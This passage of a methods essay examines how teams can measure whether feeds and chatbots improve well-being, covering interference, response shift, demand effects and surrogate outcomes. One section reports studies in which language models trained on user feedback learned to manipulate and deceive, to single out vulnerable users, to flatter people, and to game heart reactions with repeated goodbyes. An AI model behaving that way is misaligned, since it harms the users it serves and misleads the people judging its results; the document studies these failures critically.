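Even a trial with none of these problems can give a wrong estimate of a full launch's effects. Stray and colleagues changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else on Facebook, X and Reddit kept the old ones. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, people might share different posts, and politicians and journalists might write differently to reach them. The experiment could not measure these effects. Stray and colleagues expect them to reduce polarization further, which is plausible, but creators could also learn to imitate whatever the new ranking promotes.

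Researchers call it interference when one person's outcome depends on what other people receive. Two Facebook tests described in *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) show that interference can make an experiment on individuals overstate an effect as well as understate it.

In one experiment, Facebook gave more prominence to job adverts that had few applicants. When it randomised individual users, applications to jobs with no previous applicants were 71.8% higher in the group with the new ranking. But once someone in that group had applied for a job, a later application from the control group no longer counted, so the new ranking lowered the control group's figure and exaggerated the gap. Facebook also randomised whole commuting zones, areas within which people tend to live and work, so that most people competing for the same jobs had the same ranking. With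 this design, the estimated increase was 49.7%.

The second test concerned Stories, short posts that disappear after a day. Facebook hid most of the emoji replies behind a button, and viewers sent about 24% fewer of them. When Facebook randomised individual users, the number of emoji replies that creators received did not change significantly, because each creator had viewers in both groups. Facebook also randomised clusters of users who often interacted. Creators in the clusters with the new design received 6.4% fewer emoji replies, and the number of creators who got any response fell by 1.2%. Only about 40% of interactions took place within clusters, so the full effect was probably larger.

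Randomising groups gives less precise estimates than randomising individuals. The 95% interval for the jobs result was ±5.1 percentage points with individuals and ±17.8 with commuting zones, 3.5 times as wide. Matching the narrower interval would take about 12 times as many zones, and there are fewer than 20,000 in the world. Smaller groups would narrow the interval, but more of the interactions would then cross group borders. *Causal clustering* (2023) treats this as a trade-off between bias and precision.

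The cost may be lower for a survey scale. If the team surveys m people in each region, and a share ρ of the variance in scores lies between regions, the required sample grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Most of the variation in life satisfaction is between neighbours rather than between regions. If ρ, the share of variation that is between regions, is 0.01 and the team surveys 100 people per region, the required sample roughly doubles. Finding an effect of 0.05 SD without a baseline survey would then take 12,500 people across 125 regions in each group, instead of 6,280 people. If ρ were 0.05, each group would need about 37,400 people across 374 regions.

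Regional experiments work well for job adverts, but they would miss much of the response from creators with national audiences. Wherever these creators live, they will adapt to the ranking that most of their audience has. Chatbots also cause interference, through the people their users know. If a coaching app suggests complimenting a friend who is in the control group, the friend's mood may improve too, and the trial will underestimate the app's benefit.

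### How much one post contributes

Even if the team has dealt with all this and is confident that its new version raised scores, it can't tell from the experiment which of the differences between the two versions caused the gain. To test the effect of one part, the team needs to compare versions that differ only in that part.

The Challenge's two bridging rankers came close to this, because they differed only in whether they also demoted toxic posts. Polarization fell further with the demotion, but the two groups had only 1,400 and 1,312 people and the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment couldn't establish whether demoting toxic posts had helped.

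Single posts are a far harder case. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items in the feeds of 9,386 people, or about 20,900 items each. If every item contributed equally to the overall effect on polarization, and the contributions simply added up, each would account for:

0.027 SD ÷ 20,900 ≈ 0.0000013 SD

This is about one millionth of an SD. The figure only illustrates the scale of the problem, because neither assumption is realistic. A post from a close friend can matter more than a thousand adverts, and a run of hostile posts may have an effect that no single post would have. The count also includes the control group's feeds and the weeks before the new rankings started.

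If the polarization index is as stable as life satisfaction, with a correlation of 0.80 between surveys, the change in one person's score has a standard deviation of 0.63 SD even when nothing has really changed. This noise is almost half a million times the average contribution of one item. An experiment that compared people's changes in score after adding one item to their feeds would need nearly four trillion people in each group. If only one item in a hundred had any effect, each of those items would contribute 0.00013 SD, and the experiment would still need about 380 million people per group.

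For a learning algorithm, this is the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which of many earlier actions contributed to a later result. The result is also a delayed reward. It arrives weeks after the actions, when the system has shown thousands of other items, and the survey answer does not indicate which of them mattered. Crediting every item equally would not help, because the system needs to know which items to show more often.

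Researchers can still use infrequent surveys to compare whole policies, meaning rules for choosing what to show. Each person sees the choices of one policy for months, so the tiny effects of thousands of choices add up, and averaging over thousands of people removes most of the noise. The Challenge could therefore show that its rankers, taken together, reduced polarization. The survey answers alone could not determine which of two posts a ranker should put first.

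### Learning from results that arrive late

Spotify faced a similar problem when it tried to recommend podcasts that people would still be listening to two months later. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) compare the problem to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health.

The researchers tested how hard it would be to learn from overall results. They compared two policies that each made a single recommendation per user, and measured all the podcast listening that users did over the next 60 days. Even with 2.56 million recommendations, they couldn't tell the policies apart on this measure. A clear difference appeared when they counted only the time people spent on the recommended show.

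Their method relies on this narrower outcome and splits the prediction in two:

value of a recommendation = chance that the user tries the show × (1 + expected number of days they return to it)

Spotify can learn the first part quickly, because people either press play or don't. For the second part, it can use data from everyone who has discovered the show, whether through a recommendation or a search. Maystre and colleagues estimate that learning from total listening would take over 120,000 times as much data.

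In a randomised test on the app's home screen, the method raised listening to the recommended show by 81% over 60 days among users for whom the old and new policies would have picked different shows. Fewer people tried the recommended show, but those who did returned to it more often. In a longer test, changing one row of recommendations for nine weeks raised total podcast listening in the eighth week by 1.7%. It took a lasting change of policy, rather than a single recommendation, to change total listening.

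With this method, it still takes 60 days to find out whether people return to a new show. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) shortens the wait by predicting the 60-day result from the days observed so far. If many listeners return in the first week, the show will probably do well over two months. The algorithm starts with a prediction based on how listening to older shows developed, then revises it daily with new listening data. It also tracks the prediction's uncertainty, so that it doesn't rely too heavily on a few keen early listeners.

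Spotify compared this with the earlier method in a test on hundreds of millions of users. For recently released shows, each recommendation shown to a user led to over 50% more days of listening in the following 60 days. Across all shows, the gain was 7%. In simulations, the algorithm did almost as well as a hypothetical one that received the 60-day result immediately. But when Zhang and colleagues removed what it had learned from older shows, it did about as badly as one that waited the full 60 days.

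A team that wants to train on a survey scale can use only some of this. Spotify observes every user's listening every day and can tie each minute to a particular show. A team measuring life satisfaction gets answers a few times a year, only from the minority who respond, and can't tie an answer to a particular post or reply. Early signals could help with the delay if the team had enough past data to know how they relate to later scores. To learn which of a chatbot's replies changed the scores, the team would also need to link particular replies to particular changes in people's lives, as Spotify links a recommendation to a listening habit.

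Even choosing between policies becomes impractical when there are many to compare. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a feed's ranking formula often has hundreds of terms, and platforms have no agreed method for finding the weights that keep the most users coming back, although they record every visit. Experiments can cover only a few possible combinations, and differences between users that are hard to adjust for distort analyses of existing data. Comparing ten versions of a chatbot on life satisfaction would take about 22,600 people, each completing two surveys, and more if the team corrected for multiple comparisons. That is feasible for a few broad settings, such as the five levels of warmth that Kirk and colleagues tested, but not for hundreds of separate weights.

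## Telling real change from change in the answers

Suppose the chatbot team runs a sound randomised trial and finds that a new coaching mode raised scores on the Satisfaction With Life Scale by 0.10 SD. The trial shows that the mode caused the rise. Users may still be no more satisfied with their lives, because a system can also change how people answer. The formula used earlier for null results needs another term:

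measured effect = k × true effect + b

As before, k is the share of a real change that shows up in the score. The new term, b, is how much higher people with the coaching mode would score than people without it if both groups were equally satisfied. Random assignment cancels out answering habits that both groups share, such as a reluctance to choose the top option, but not a habit that the coaching mode created. If k is 1, the team would see the same result whether satisfaction rose by 0.10 SD and b was zero, or satisfaction did not change and b was 0.10 SD.

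### Answers that please the researchers

Participants who guess the purpose of a study may give the answers they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. Someone who has used a coaching mode for a month can easily guess what its makers want to hear, and has more reason to say it out of politeness than someone on a waiting list. Zhao and colleagues reduced this difference between groups by having their control group give up AI too, for a day.

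*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, 2018) describes a method in which researchers deliberately signal to participants which answers they expect. If participants' own guesses about what researchers expect influence them less than an open hint does, the answers under opposite hints set bounds on the demand effect. Over 11 classic tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 SD. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether an ill-intentioned researcher could produce a false result by pushing answers up in one condition and down in the other. They found no case in which this removed or reversed an effect, either in the laboratory or in two online pools. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that good design is normally enough.

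This is less reassuring for the chatbot team than for economists, who often care mainly about an effect's direction. A bias of 0.13 SD would be nearly five times the fall in polarization in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The real bias is probably much smaller, since few studies openly tell people what to answer, and a hidden change in ranking gives participants few clues about the expected answer. The risk is greatest when a study compares users of a visible product with people on a waiting list. In that case, the team can add a sentence to the final survey for a random half of each group, saying that it expects coaching users to be more satisfied. If the sentence widens the gap between the groups by only 0.02 SD, politeness is unlikely to explain a rise of 0.10 SD.

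### Mood and repeated questions

People asked about their whole lives may answer partly from how they feel at that moment. In a famous 1983 study, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore had students telephoned on sunny or rainy days. Students reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days, but only if the caller had not drawn attention to the weather. According to the abstract of *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, this experiment had 84 participants, or about 14 for each combination of weather and wording.

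*Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) gives good reasons to doubt the result. The difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who had married and people who had been widowed in the past year. An Australian study with 90,000 observations found almost no effect of weather, as did an American study of a million people, even on unseasonably sunny or cloudy days. But as Simonsohn acknowledges, these studies don't show what a stronger influence on mood would do, because weather hardly changes mood.

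A chatbot can be such an influence if the survey appears right after a pleasant conversation. The team can test this by randomising the delay between a user's last conversation and the survey. If the coaching mode raises life satisfaction by 0.10 SD when users answer at once but by 0.02 SD when they answer three days later, most of the rise was probably mood. Statistically adjusting for mood would be a worse test, because a real improvement in someone's life should also improve their mood, so the adjustment would remove part of the real effect.

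Answering a survey can itself change later answers. Anvari and Lakens's participants rated their positive feelings lower the second time even when they said they felt the same. Comparing the two groups in a trial removes this effect if it is equal in both. But a monthly questionnaire might prompt coaching users to notice their progress, while the other group has none to notice. To test for this, the team can skip the first survey for a random half of each group and check whether the coaching mode has the same effect in both halves. Detecting a difference of 0.05 SD between the two effects would take about 12,600 people in each of the four groups, without any baseline adjustment.

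### When people change their standards

In 1979, George Howard and colleagues studied a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet said in interviews that the course had helped. As *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* recounts, Howard's group suspected that participants had changed their standard for what counts as dogmatic, and called this change a response shift.

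*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of response shift. In recalibration, people change their standards, so that a 5 no longer means what it did. In reprioritization, they change how much each part of the construct matters to them, and in reconceptualization, they change what they take the construct to be. A coaching chatbot could cause all three by persuading users to expect more from their friendships, to care less about money, or to think of a good life as a useful one rather than a pleasant one.

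Howard's group proposed what is now called the then-test. After the programme, people rate themselves as they are now and again as they were before it, so that they apply the same standard to both. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a patient who rated his pain as 8 before treatment and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he thought the 8 should have been a 6, which reduced his improvement from three points to one. But the then-test relies on memory, and a user who believes the coaching worked may remember the past as worse than it was.

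Another test looks for questions whose answers no longer fit with the rest. It assumes that:

average answer to question j = τⱼ + λⱼ × average level of the construct

Here λ is how strongly answers to the question follow the construct, and τ sets the answer people give at a particular level of it. *Longitudinal Internal Validity of the Quality of Life after Brain Injury* describes three checks that researchers make in order when comparing the two surveys. They check whether the same questions still belong together, then whether each λ is unchanged, and then whether the cut-offs between answer options, which serve as τ, are unchanged. A failure of the first check suggests reconceptualization, a failure of the second suggests reprioritization, and a failure of the third suggests recalibration.

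The test can detect a question that moves out of line with the others, but not a change of standards that affects every question in proportion to its λ. Suppose users' standards rise on every question, and each τ falls by c × λ. The equation then gives the same average answers as if life satisfaction itself had fallen by c.

Müller, Verdam and colleagues (2022), in *Response Shift After Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Targeting Severe Fatigue*, applied this kind of test to three randomised trials with 452 patients. In every trial they found a response shift among treated patients and none in the control group. For example, "I tire easily" became a more important sign of fatigue for patients with cancer or diabetes. Allowing for these shifts did not change the estimated benefit. But the benefit was large, so a shift in one of eight questions was unlikely to matter. Fatigue fell by 8 to 16 points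 more in the therapy groups, on a scale from 8 to 56.

Response shift could matter more when the effect being measured is small. Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed 150 studies, nearly all of which found some response shift, although only 16% of the 4,868 individual tests did. For recalibration, a change in the standards people use when they answer, median sizes were mostly 0.20–0.30 SD. An app is unlikely to change people's standards as much as a serious illness does, but a shift one-tenth the size of those medians would match many of the effects found in feed experiments.

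The bias can run in either direction. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* describes a trial with 155 patients in which recalibration made depression after treatment look worse than it was, especially for patients in psychotherapy compared with those on medication. A chatbot that encourages reflection might likewise do more good than users' scores show. Conversely, *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative studies, found that patients recalibrate partly by comparing themselves with people in poorer health. A feed full of posts about other people's misfortunes might raise life satisfaction scores in the same way.

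### Questions that match the treatment too closely

In the feed and chatbot experiments, answers were more likely to change when the question was closely related to what the system had changed. Such questions make a scale more responsive, but they can also make its results misleading. Education researchers know this problem well, because the people who design a teaching programme often write the test used to evaluate it.

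| Source of the estimate | Developers' or researchers' own tests | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Marta Pellegrini's analysis of reading and maths studies | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 54 effects from 32 trials | 0.24 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Both kinds of test within one study | 0.24–0.32 SD larger | |

The first row comes from a HuffPost blog post. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2026) is the source for the other two. The second row is its own analysis, and the third is a result it cites from Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin. Wolf and Harbatkin's data covered 373 studies and 1,553 effects, according to EdCentral, an education website. They found that differences in study quality, in how well schools carried out the programme, and in the pupils did not explain the gap. The two kinds of test seemed to measure constructs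 that overlap only a little.

The larger figure is sometimes the right one. An independent reading test may contain few of the words that a vocabulary programme taught, and so miss real learning. Gilbert and Soland examined individual questions to find the source of the extra effect. Effects varied more between questions on researchers' own tests than on independent tests, and this variation explained about 15% of the gap. In one vocabulary trial, the average effect was about 0.5 SD, but the effect on the word "settle" was over 3 SD. The programme reportedly had not taught that word directly, so teaching to the test can't fully explain the gap.

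The AI counterpart is a feed designed to promote posts that show both sides of an argument, and judged by asking users how often they see both sides. The answers will improve if the ranking works at all. This confirms that exposure changed, which is the first link in the chain from action to report, but users may be no more open to the other side. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbot seemed much more like a friend than the cold one did, but users' emotional health stayed the same.

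One closely matched question can produce the entire effect on a scale. Suppose a scale averages ten questions whose answers correlate at 0.40 with one another. If a system raises one answer by 0.5 SD and doesn't change the other nine, the total rises by 0.07 SD, which could be mistaken for a typical effect on a broad outcome. The team should report the effect on each question and recalculate the effect on the total with each question left out in turn. Gilbert and Soland cite a trial in which dropping one question cut the effect by 40%.

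Studies commissioned by a programme's developers found effects 1.7 times as large as those in independent studies of the same programme, according to a summary from SREE (2020), an education research society. This may be partly because developers are more likely to withhold disappointing results.

### When the answers become the reward

So far the system has changed people's answers by accident. Once developers train it to raise a score, any way of changing the answers earns a reward, including flattery and changing what people want.

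*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) explains that most alignment methods can reward a system for changing a person's preferences, because they assume those preferences are fixed. Suppose a user wants close friendships and would rate a chatbot's help with that 4 out of 10. If the chatbot instead leads the user to prefer constant reassurance, which it can easily supply, the user may later rate it 9, though it might deserve a 2 by the user's original wishes. Scoring everything by those original wishes wouldn't solve the problem, because people also change their minds for good reasons. This theoretical paper compares eight ways of defining what the system should aim for, and finds that each either permits unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious.

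In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling, because an auditor who read conversations with 100 random users would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

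In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can attach to a reply. They had reasons to trust this signal. New users who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using the chatbot. A model that predicted hearts had also ranked ten earlier chatbots almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95 with live results), but none of those chatbots had been trained to earn hearts.

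| Weight on hearts in training | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, so the trained chatbots learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to a user who had not finished. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The 28% gain in hearts amounted to 28 more per 100,000 replies. Training on predicted life satisfaction would have the same problem, because a prediction that works for ordinary chatbots may not work for one trained to score well on it.

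Flattery is a more serious shortcut than saying goodbye. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one became more convinced that they were in the right, by 1.0 points on a seven-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.5 points. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. The experiment measured intentions rather than actual apologies, but training on these ratings would favour the chatbot that left people less willing to reconcile.

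*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in over 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The researchers used a classifier to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. Flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because only some users leave ratings, and those who seek validation may also be generous raters. In the wider sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common type of severe case, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

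### Four checks on a rise in scores

The COSMIN authors, in their reply to Angst, describe testing a scale's responsiveness as a continuous process of gathering evidence, with no single criterion that settles it. Their rule of writing predictions down in advance, including their size, also works for judging a system. For the coaching mode, which raised life satisfaction by 0.10 SD, the team might predict:

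| Check | Prediction |
|---|---|
| An independent measure agrees | Friends' ratings of the user's satisfaction rise by 0.05 SD |
| Behaviour agrees | Users do more of what the coaching encourages, such as seeing friends |
| The effect outlasts exposure | At least half remains a month after the mode is switched off |
| Unrelated scales stay still | Satisfaction with local public transport does not change |

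An independent measure should come from people outside the team, and the system must never have trained on it. Users' friends can provide useful ratings because the chatbot has not flattered them, though they may know about the coaching and expect it to work. Behaviour is harder to fake than a general self-rating, but only if the team observes it or asks about specific events. Goodwill can inflate answers to "Is your social life better?" more easily than answers to "How many evenings did you spend with friends last week?"

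To test whether the effect lasts, the team has to withdraw the mode from a random group of users and compare them with people who never had it. Some users may resent losing it, which would lower their scores even if their lives hadn't changed, so the team should wait until the annoyance has passed before running the survey.

The unrelated scale estimates b directly. If people who use the coaching system also become happier with the buses, they are probably just answering more generously. The scale must cover a topic the system could not affect, and the estimate must be precise. With 2,260 people per group and a correlation of 0.80 between surveys, the 95% interval is ±0.035 SD, which is narrow enough to rule out more generous answering as the source of the whole 0.10 SD difference.

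### When the checks disagree

A failed check is weak evidence against a real improvement if the check was unlikely to detect one. Suppose the team thinks there is a 75% chance that the improvement is real, and friends' ratings then show no significant rise. That chance falls only to 68% if the check had 30% power, but to 24% if it had 90% power. This assumes that friends' ratings would not rise without a real improvement.

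When a powerful check fails, the pattern helps show what changed. In the PEACH trial, people who wanted less of a trait reported a clear decrease, but their friends' ratings did not change significantly. Many of these people wanted fewer negative emotions, which friends can easily miss, so the result is better evidence that people saw themselves differently than that their personality changed. An effect that disappears once the system is gone may still have been real while it lasted, and the team can claim a better mood but not a lasting change in satisfaction. If the unrelated scale rises by 0.04 SD, a reasonable estimate of the real gain is 0.06 SD, provided generosity affects both scales equally.

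Users' behaviour may also improve while their scores stay flat or fall, because their standards may have risen as their lives improved. The team should interview users and run a then-test to check for this before abandoning the coaching mode.

The opposite conflict, where scores rise but behaviour gets worse, should stop a launch. A user may be pleased that a chatbot agreed their sister was wrong, and then not call her for a year. The team could ask such users again some months later, when they know how things turned out. Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent messages drafted by a chatbot and later regretted it, some of whom wrote, "It wasn't me."

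## Choosing what to optimise when the outcome that matters barely moves

A team that can trust a rise in scores still has to decide which scores to pursue. Single changes to a feed or chatbot usually have little effect on the outcomes people care about most, such as loneliness and satisfaction with life. This suggests an argument against using stable scales as anchors:

1. An objective must distinguish better actions from worse ones.
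2. A scale that the system's actions barely move cannot do this with a realistic number of users.
3. Scales of stable traits, such as life satisfaction and political ideology, barely move.

If all three premises are true, stable scales make poor objectives.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of any measure a system uses to choose between two posts. It is too strict for an anchor, which defines what counts as better, because other measures can be used for the daily choices. A school can aim for its pupils to do well as adults without using adult earnings to choose next week's lesson. But the anchor must at some point be able to show that the team was wrong, or it has no influence on what the team does.

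Whether the second premise holds depends on the decision. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts three days to three months. Suppose a platform launches 100 of the changes it tests, and together they raise life satisfaction by 0.05 SD. If the effects add up, the average launch contributes 0.0005 SD.

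| What the team compares | Effect on life satisfaction | People per group, with a baseline survey |
|---|---|---|
| One average launch with the old version | 0.0005 SD | 22.6 million |
| One unusually large change with the old version | 0.02 SD | 14,100 |
| All 100 launches with a one-year holdout | 0.05 SD | 2,930 |

The same scale is useless for judging an average launch, because each change has so little effect, but it is practical for judging the year's work. A platform can run many experiments with the same survey answers, because it randomises people separately for each one.

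The third premise confuses stability with unresponsiveness. As the panel studies showed, a scale on which people keep their relative positions can still respond to a new influence. Scales of passing states can also fail to move. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, affective polarization and social trust changed, but the WHO-5, a scale of recent mood, did not. The premise would be better if it referred to scales that measure something only distantly related to what the system changes. Life satisfaction scales usually fit that description, but so do scales of recent mood if the system is a news feed.

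The revised argument rules out using life satisfaction to rank posts or judge ordinary launches, but it doesn't rule out using the scale in a holdout.

### Three objections

A scale that doesn't move may be correctly showing that nothing changed. If a chatbot has no influence on political ideology, the team should want a precise null result. If a company has advertised greater life satisfaction and a large holdout experiment finds no increase, it should withdraw the claim. Teams therefore have good reason to keep measuring such outcomes, but the results won't help them choose between two versions of a chatbot if both produce the same null result.

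Choosing measures because they move also favours trivial ones. For example, the most responsive question about a feed would be whether people saw the posts it had just promoted. Worse, a measure can move quickly in a misleading direction. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant. People put more effort into rewording their searches, which could be mistaken for engagement, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Sigerson and colleagues also note that larger experiments can rely on less sensitive measures that are better aligned with the goal. A reasonable rule is therefore to use the measure closest to the final goal, provided the experiment is large enough to detect a change in it.

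A scale that changes slowly can reveal harm that builds up over time. Suppose a feed lowers life satisfaction by 0.005 SD a month. After two weeks the loss is 0.0025 SD, and a launch test would need about 904,000 people per group to detect it. After a year the loss is 0.06 SD, which a holdout could detect with about 2,040 people per group.

According to most of the workshop's participants, short tests rarely get the direction of a long-term effect wrong. Netflix found that in 95% of 200 experiments, the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months. However, reversals were more common for changes to content quality, which a team concerned with well-being is especially likely to make. When Facebook began sending only relevant notifications, time spent on the app fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. These comparisons concern usage and revenue, so they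 can't show how often effects on well-being reverse.

### Life satisfaction in evaluation and training

Anderson and colleagues, whose proposal for a well-being mode opened this discussion, divide the work in a similar way. To evaluate such a mode in studies, they recommend the Satisfaction With Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, a questionnaire on positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. They also want providers to ask willing users follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Providers would use the answers for evaluation first, and as training signals only "where validated".

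They describe three kinds of training signal, from least to most expensive. The first is a score for behaviour within a single reply, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. The second is a model's prediction of how a conversation will turn out, based on its first part. The third comes from collecting outcomes later and preferring whole conversations that left people with less regret or greater clarity.

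The last option works much better with regret than with life satisfaction. Suppose one version of a chatbot raises life satisfaction by 0.05 SD over a month and another has no effect. If the team compares the change in score for one user of each version, the user of the better version will show the greater improvement only 52% of the time. Regret about following the chatbot's advice depends much more directly on the conversation. If answers about regret differed by 0.5 SD between the versions, the user of the better version would report less regret 64% of the time.

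Some critics call long-term measurement too noisy. Anderson and colleagues reply that the current alternative is to optimise for engagement and retention, which can also shape people's lives, and that nobody audits those effects. That is a good argument for measuring well-being, but it doesn't make a noisy score usable for training. The condition that providers validate the signal first is therefore essential, and they would have to validate it again after training, as the chatbots trained to earn hearts showed.

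### Predicting answers about single posts

Platforms already train models on surveys about single items. In January 2026, Meta described a model for Reels, Facebook's short videos, that predicts answers to the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Meta shows the question in a random sample of viewing sessions. It reduces the five-point answers to two categories, then trains a small model that uses the main ranking system's existing predictions to estimate the probability that a user is satisfied with a video. Videos with a high probability get a modest boost in the ranking, and those with a low one move down.

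When Meta's earlier rule of thumb identified a video as matching a user's interests, it was right 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The ratings confirm that the model does what Meta trained it to do. The reported gains are in interest, engagement and retention, so they don't show whether anyone was better off.

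A second group at Meta chose a question for its ability to predict behaviour. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a statistical model that predicted who would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Answers about whether a video was worth people's time or matched their interests did not improve the predictions significantly.

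This is consistent with Meta's finding that ranking by interest improved retention. Showing everyone better-matched videos can bring more people back even if one person's opinion of one video only weakly predicts whether they will return tomorrow.

Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a model to predict the answers for all posts. The ranker boosted a post when the predicted chance of a favourable answer was above 0.76 and demoted it when the chance fell below 0.38. It left posts between those values alone because the predictions were too uncertain. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues say these results don't establish longer-term value for users. The question is also flawed as a measure of value, because someone who can't stop watching could honestly answer "very likely".

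Ratings may be a poor guide to well-being. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Marker, Lehman and Schwartz, 2026) compared the ratings in book reviews with what reviewers wrote. The ratings correlated only loosely with most aspects of well-being expressed in the text, and more closely with immediate pleasure than with lasting benefits such as meaning. Reviews don't measure how reviewers' lives are going, and books differ from short videos, so the study is more a reason for caution than an estimate of how closely video ratings track well-being.

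A ranker does little for readers if its predictions correlate weakly with survey answers and those answers correlate weakly with benefit to the reader. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Suppose the actual answers correlate at 0.3 with how much each post benefits the reader, and the predictions contain no other information about that benefit. If a ranker selects posts whose predicted answers are 1 SD better, the actual answers improve by 0.2 SD and the benefit by only 0.06 SD, measured against the usual variation between posts.

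### Asking about a session

Someone can watch twenty videos that each match their interests and still wish they had spent the evening differently. Bakhshi and colleagues suggest surveying people about whole sessions as a next step, and think systems could optimise for the answers directly. Each answer arrives within minutes and covers dozens of posts, rather than the thousands covered by a question about the past two weeks.

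Session questions also allow a more efficient experiment. The team can give the same person the new ranking in one session and the old one in another, in random order, so that stable differences between people cancel out. If a person's answers in two sessions correlate at 0.40, the number of people needed is:

n = 2.8² × 2 × (1 − 0.40) ÷ d² = 9.4 ÷ d²

For an effect of 0.05 SD, this design needs about 3,760 people answering twice, or 7,520 answers, compared with 12,560 answers for two separate groups answering once. The design works only for effects that end with the session. If the new ranking starts a conversation between friends that continues the next day, some of the new ranking's effect will count toward the old one.

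Questions about the past week or two can pick up what happens between sessions, such as meeting a friend after exchanging messages. But they rely more on memory than session questions do, and more of what they cover has nothing to do with the product. A team can use session questions to find out whether people had a better time, and questions about the past week or two to find out whether that led to anything afterwards.

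### Predicting a later outcome from early measures

If the team wants to know about loneliness next year, it can try to predict it from what changed in the first two weeks. Medical researchers have long used surrogates in this way, for example by treating the size of a tumour as a guide to survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction:

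index = expected later outcome, given a person's early measures and background

estimated long-term effect = average index with the new version − average index with the old version

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) explain the procedure in three steps in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*. Researchers first fit a model that predicts later outcomes from early measures, using data on people for whom they already know both. They then apply the model to everyone in the new experiment and compare the average predictions for the two groups.

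Suppose that, in a platform's past surveys, people whose exchanges with friends were 1 SD more frequent were 0.20 SD less lonely a year later, holding their sense of connection constant. People who felt 1 SD more connected were 0.10 SD less lonely, holding exchanges constant. If a new ranking raises exchanges by 0.10 SD and connection by 0.05 SD, the predicted effect on loneliness is:

(−0.20 × 0.10) + (−0.10 × 0.05) = −0.025 SD

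The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the early measures capture every way the new ranking affects later loneliness. Among people with the same early measures and background, those who had the new ranking must later be as lonely, on average, as those who had the old one. The relation between early measures and later loneliness must also be the same in the past data as in the experiment.

Surrogacy fails if the ranking affects loneliness in a way the early measures don't capture, perhaps by showing people parties they missed. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that it can also fail when the early measures capture every route, if something unmeasured influences both the early and the later outcome. For instance, sociable people exchange more messages and are less lonely anyway. If sociability accounts for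 half of the 0.20 in the example, the true effect is −0.015 SD instead of −0.025.

Medicine has a well-known case of a surrogate failing badly. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with death from heart disease. Regulators approved it on that basis, but later trials found that it increased cardiac deaths. Athey and colleagues give an online example. Clicks on informative adverts may predict purchases, but a clickbait advert can raise clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the measure would reduce the error. One workshop participant described how a company could spoil its own surrogate. If people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a team can send everyone a notification every seven days and raise activity on day 7 without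 raising it on day 60.

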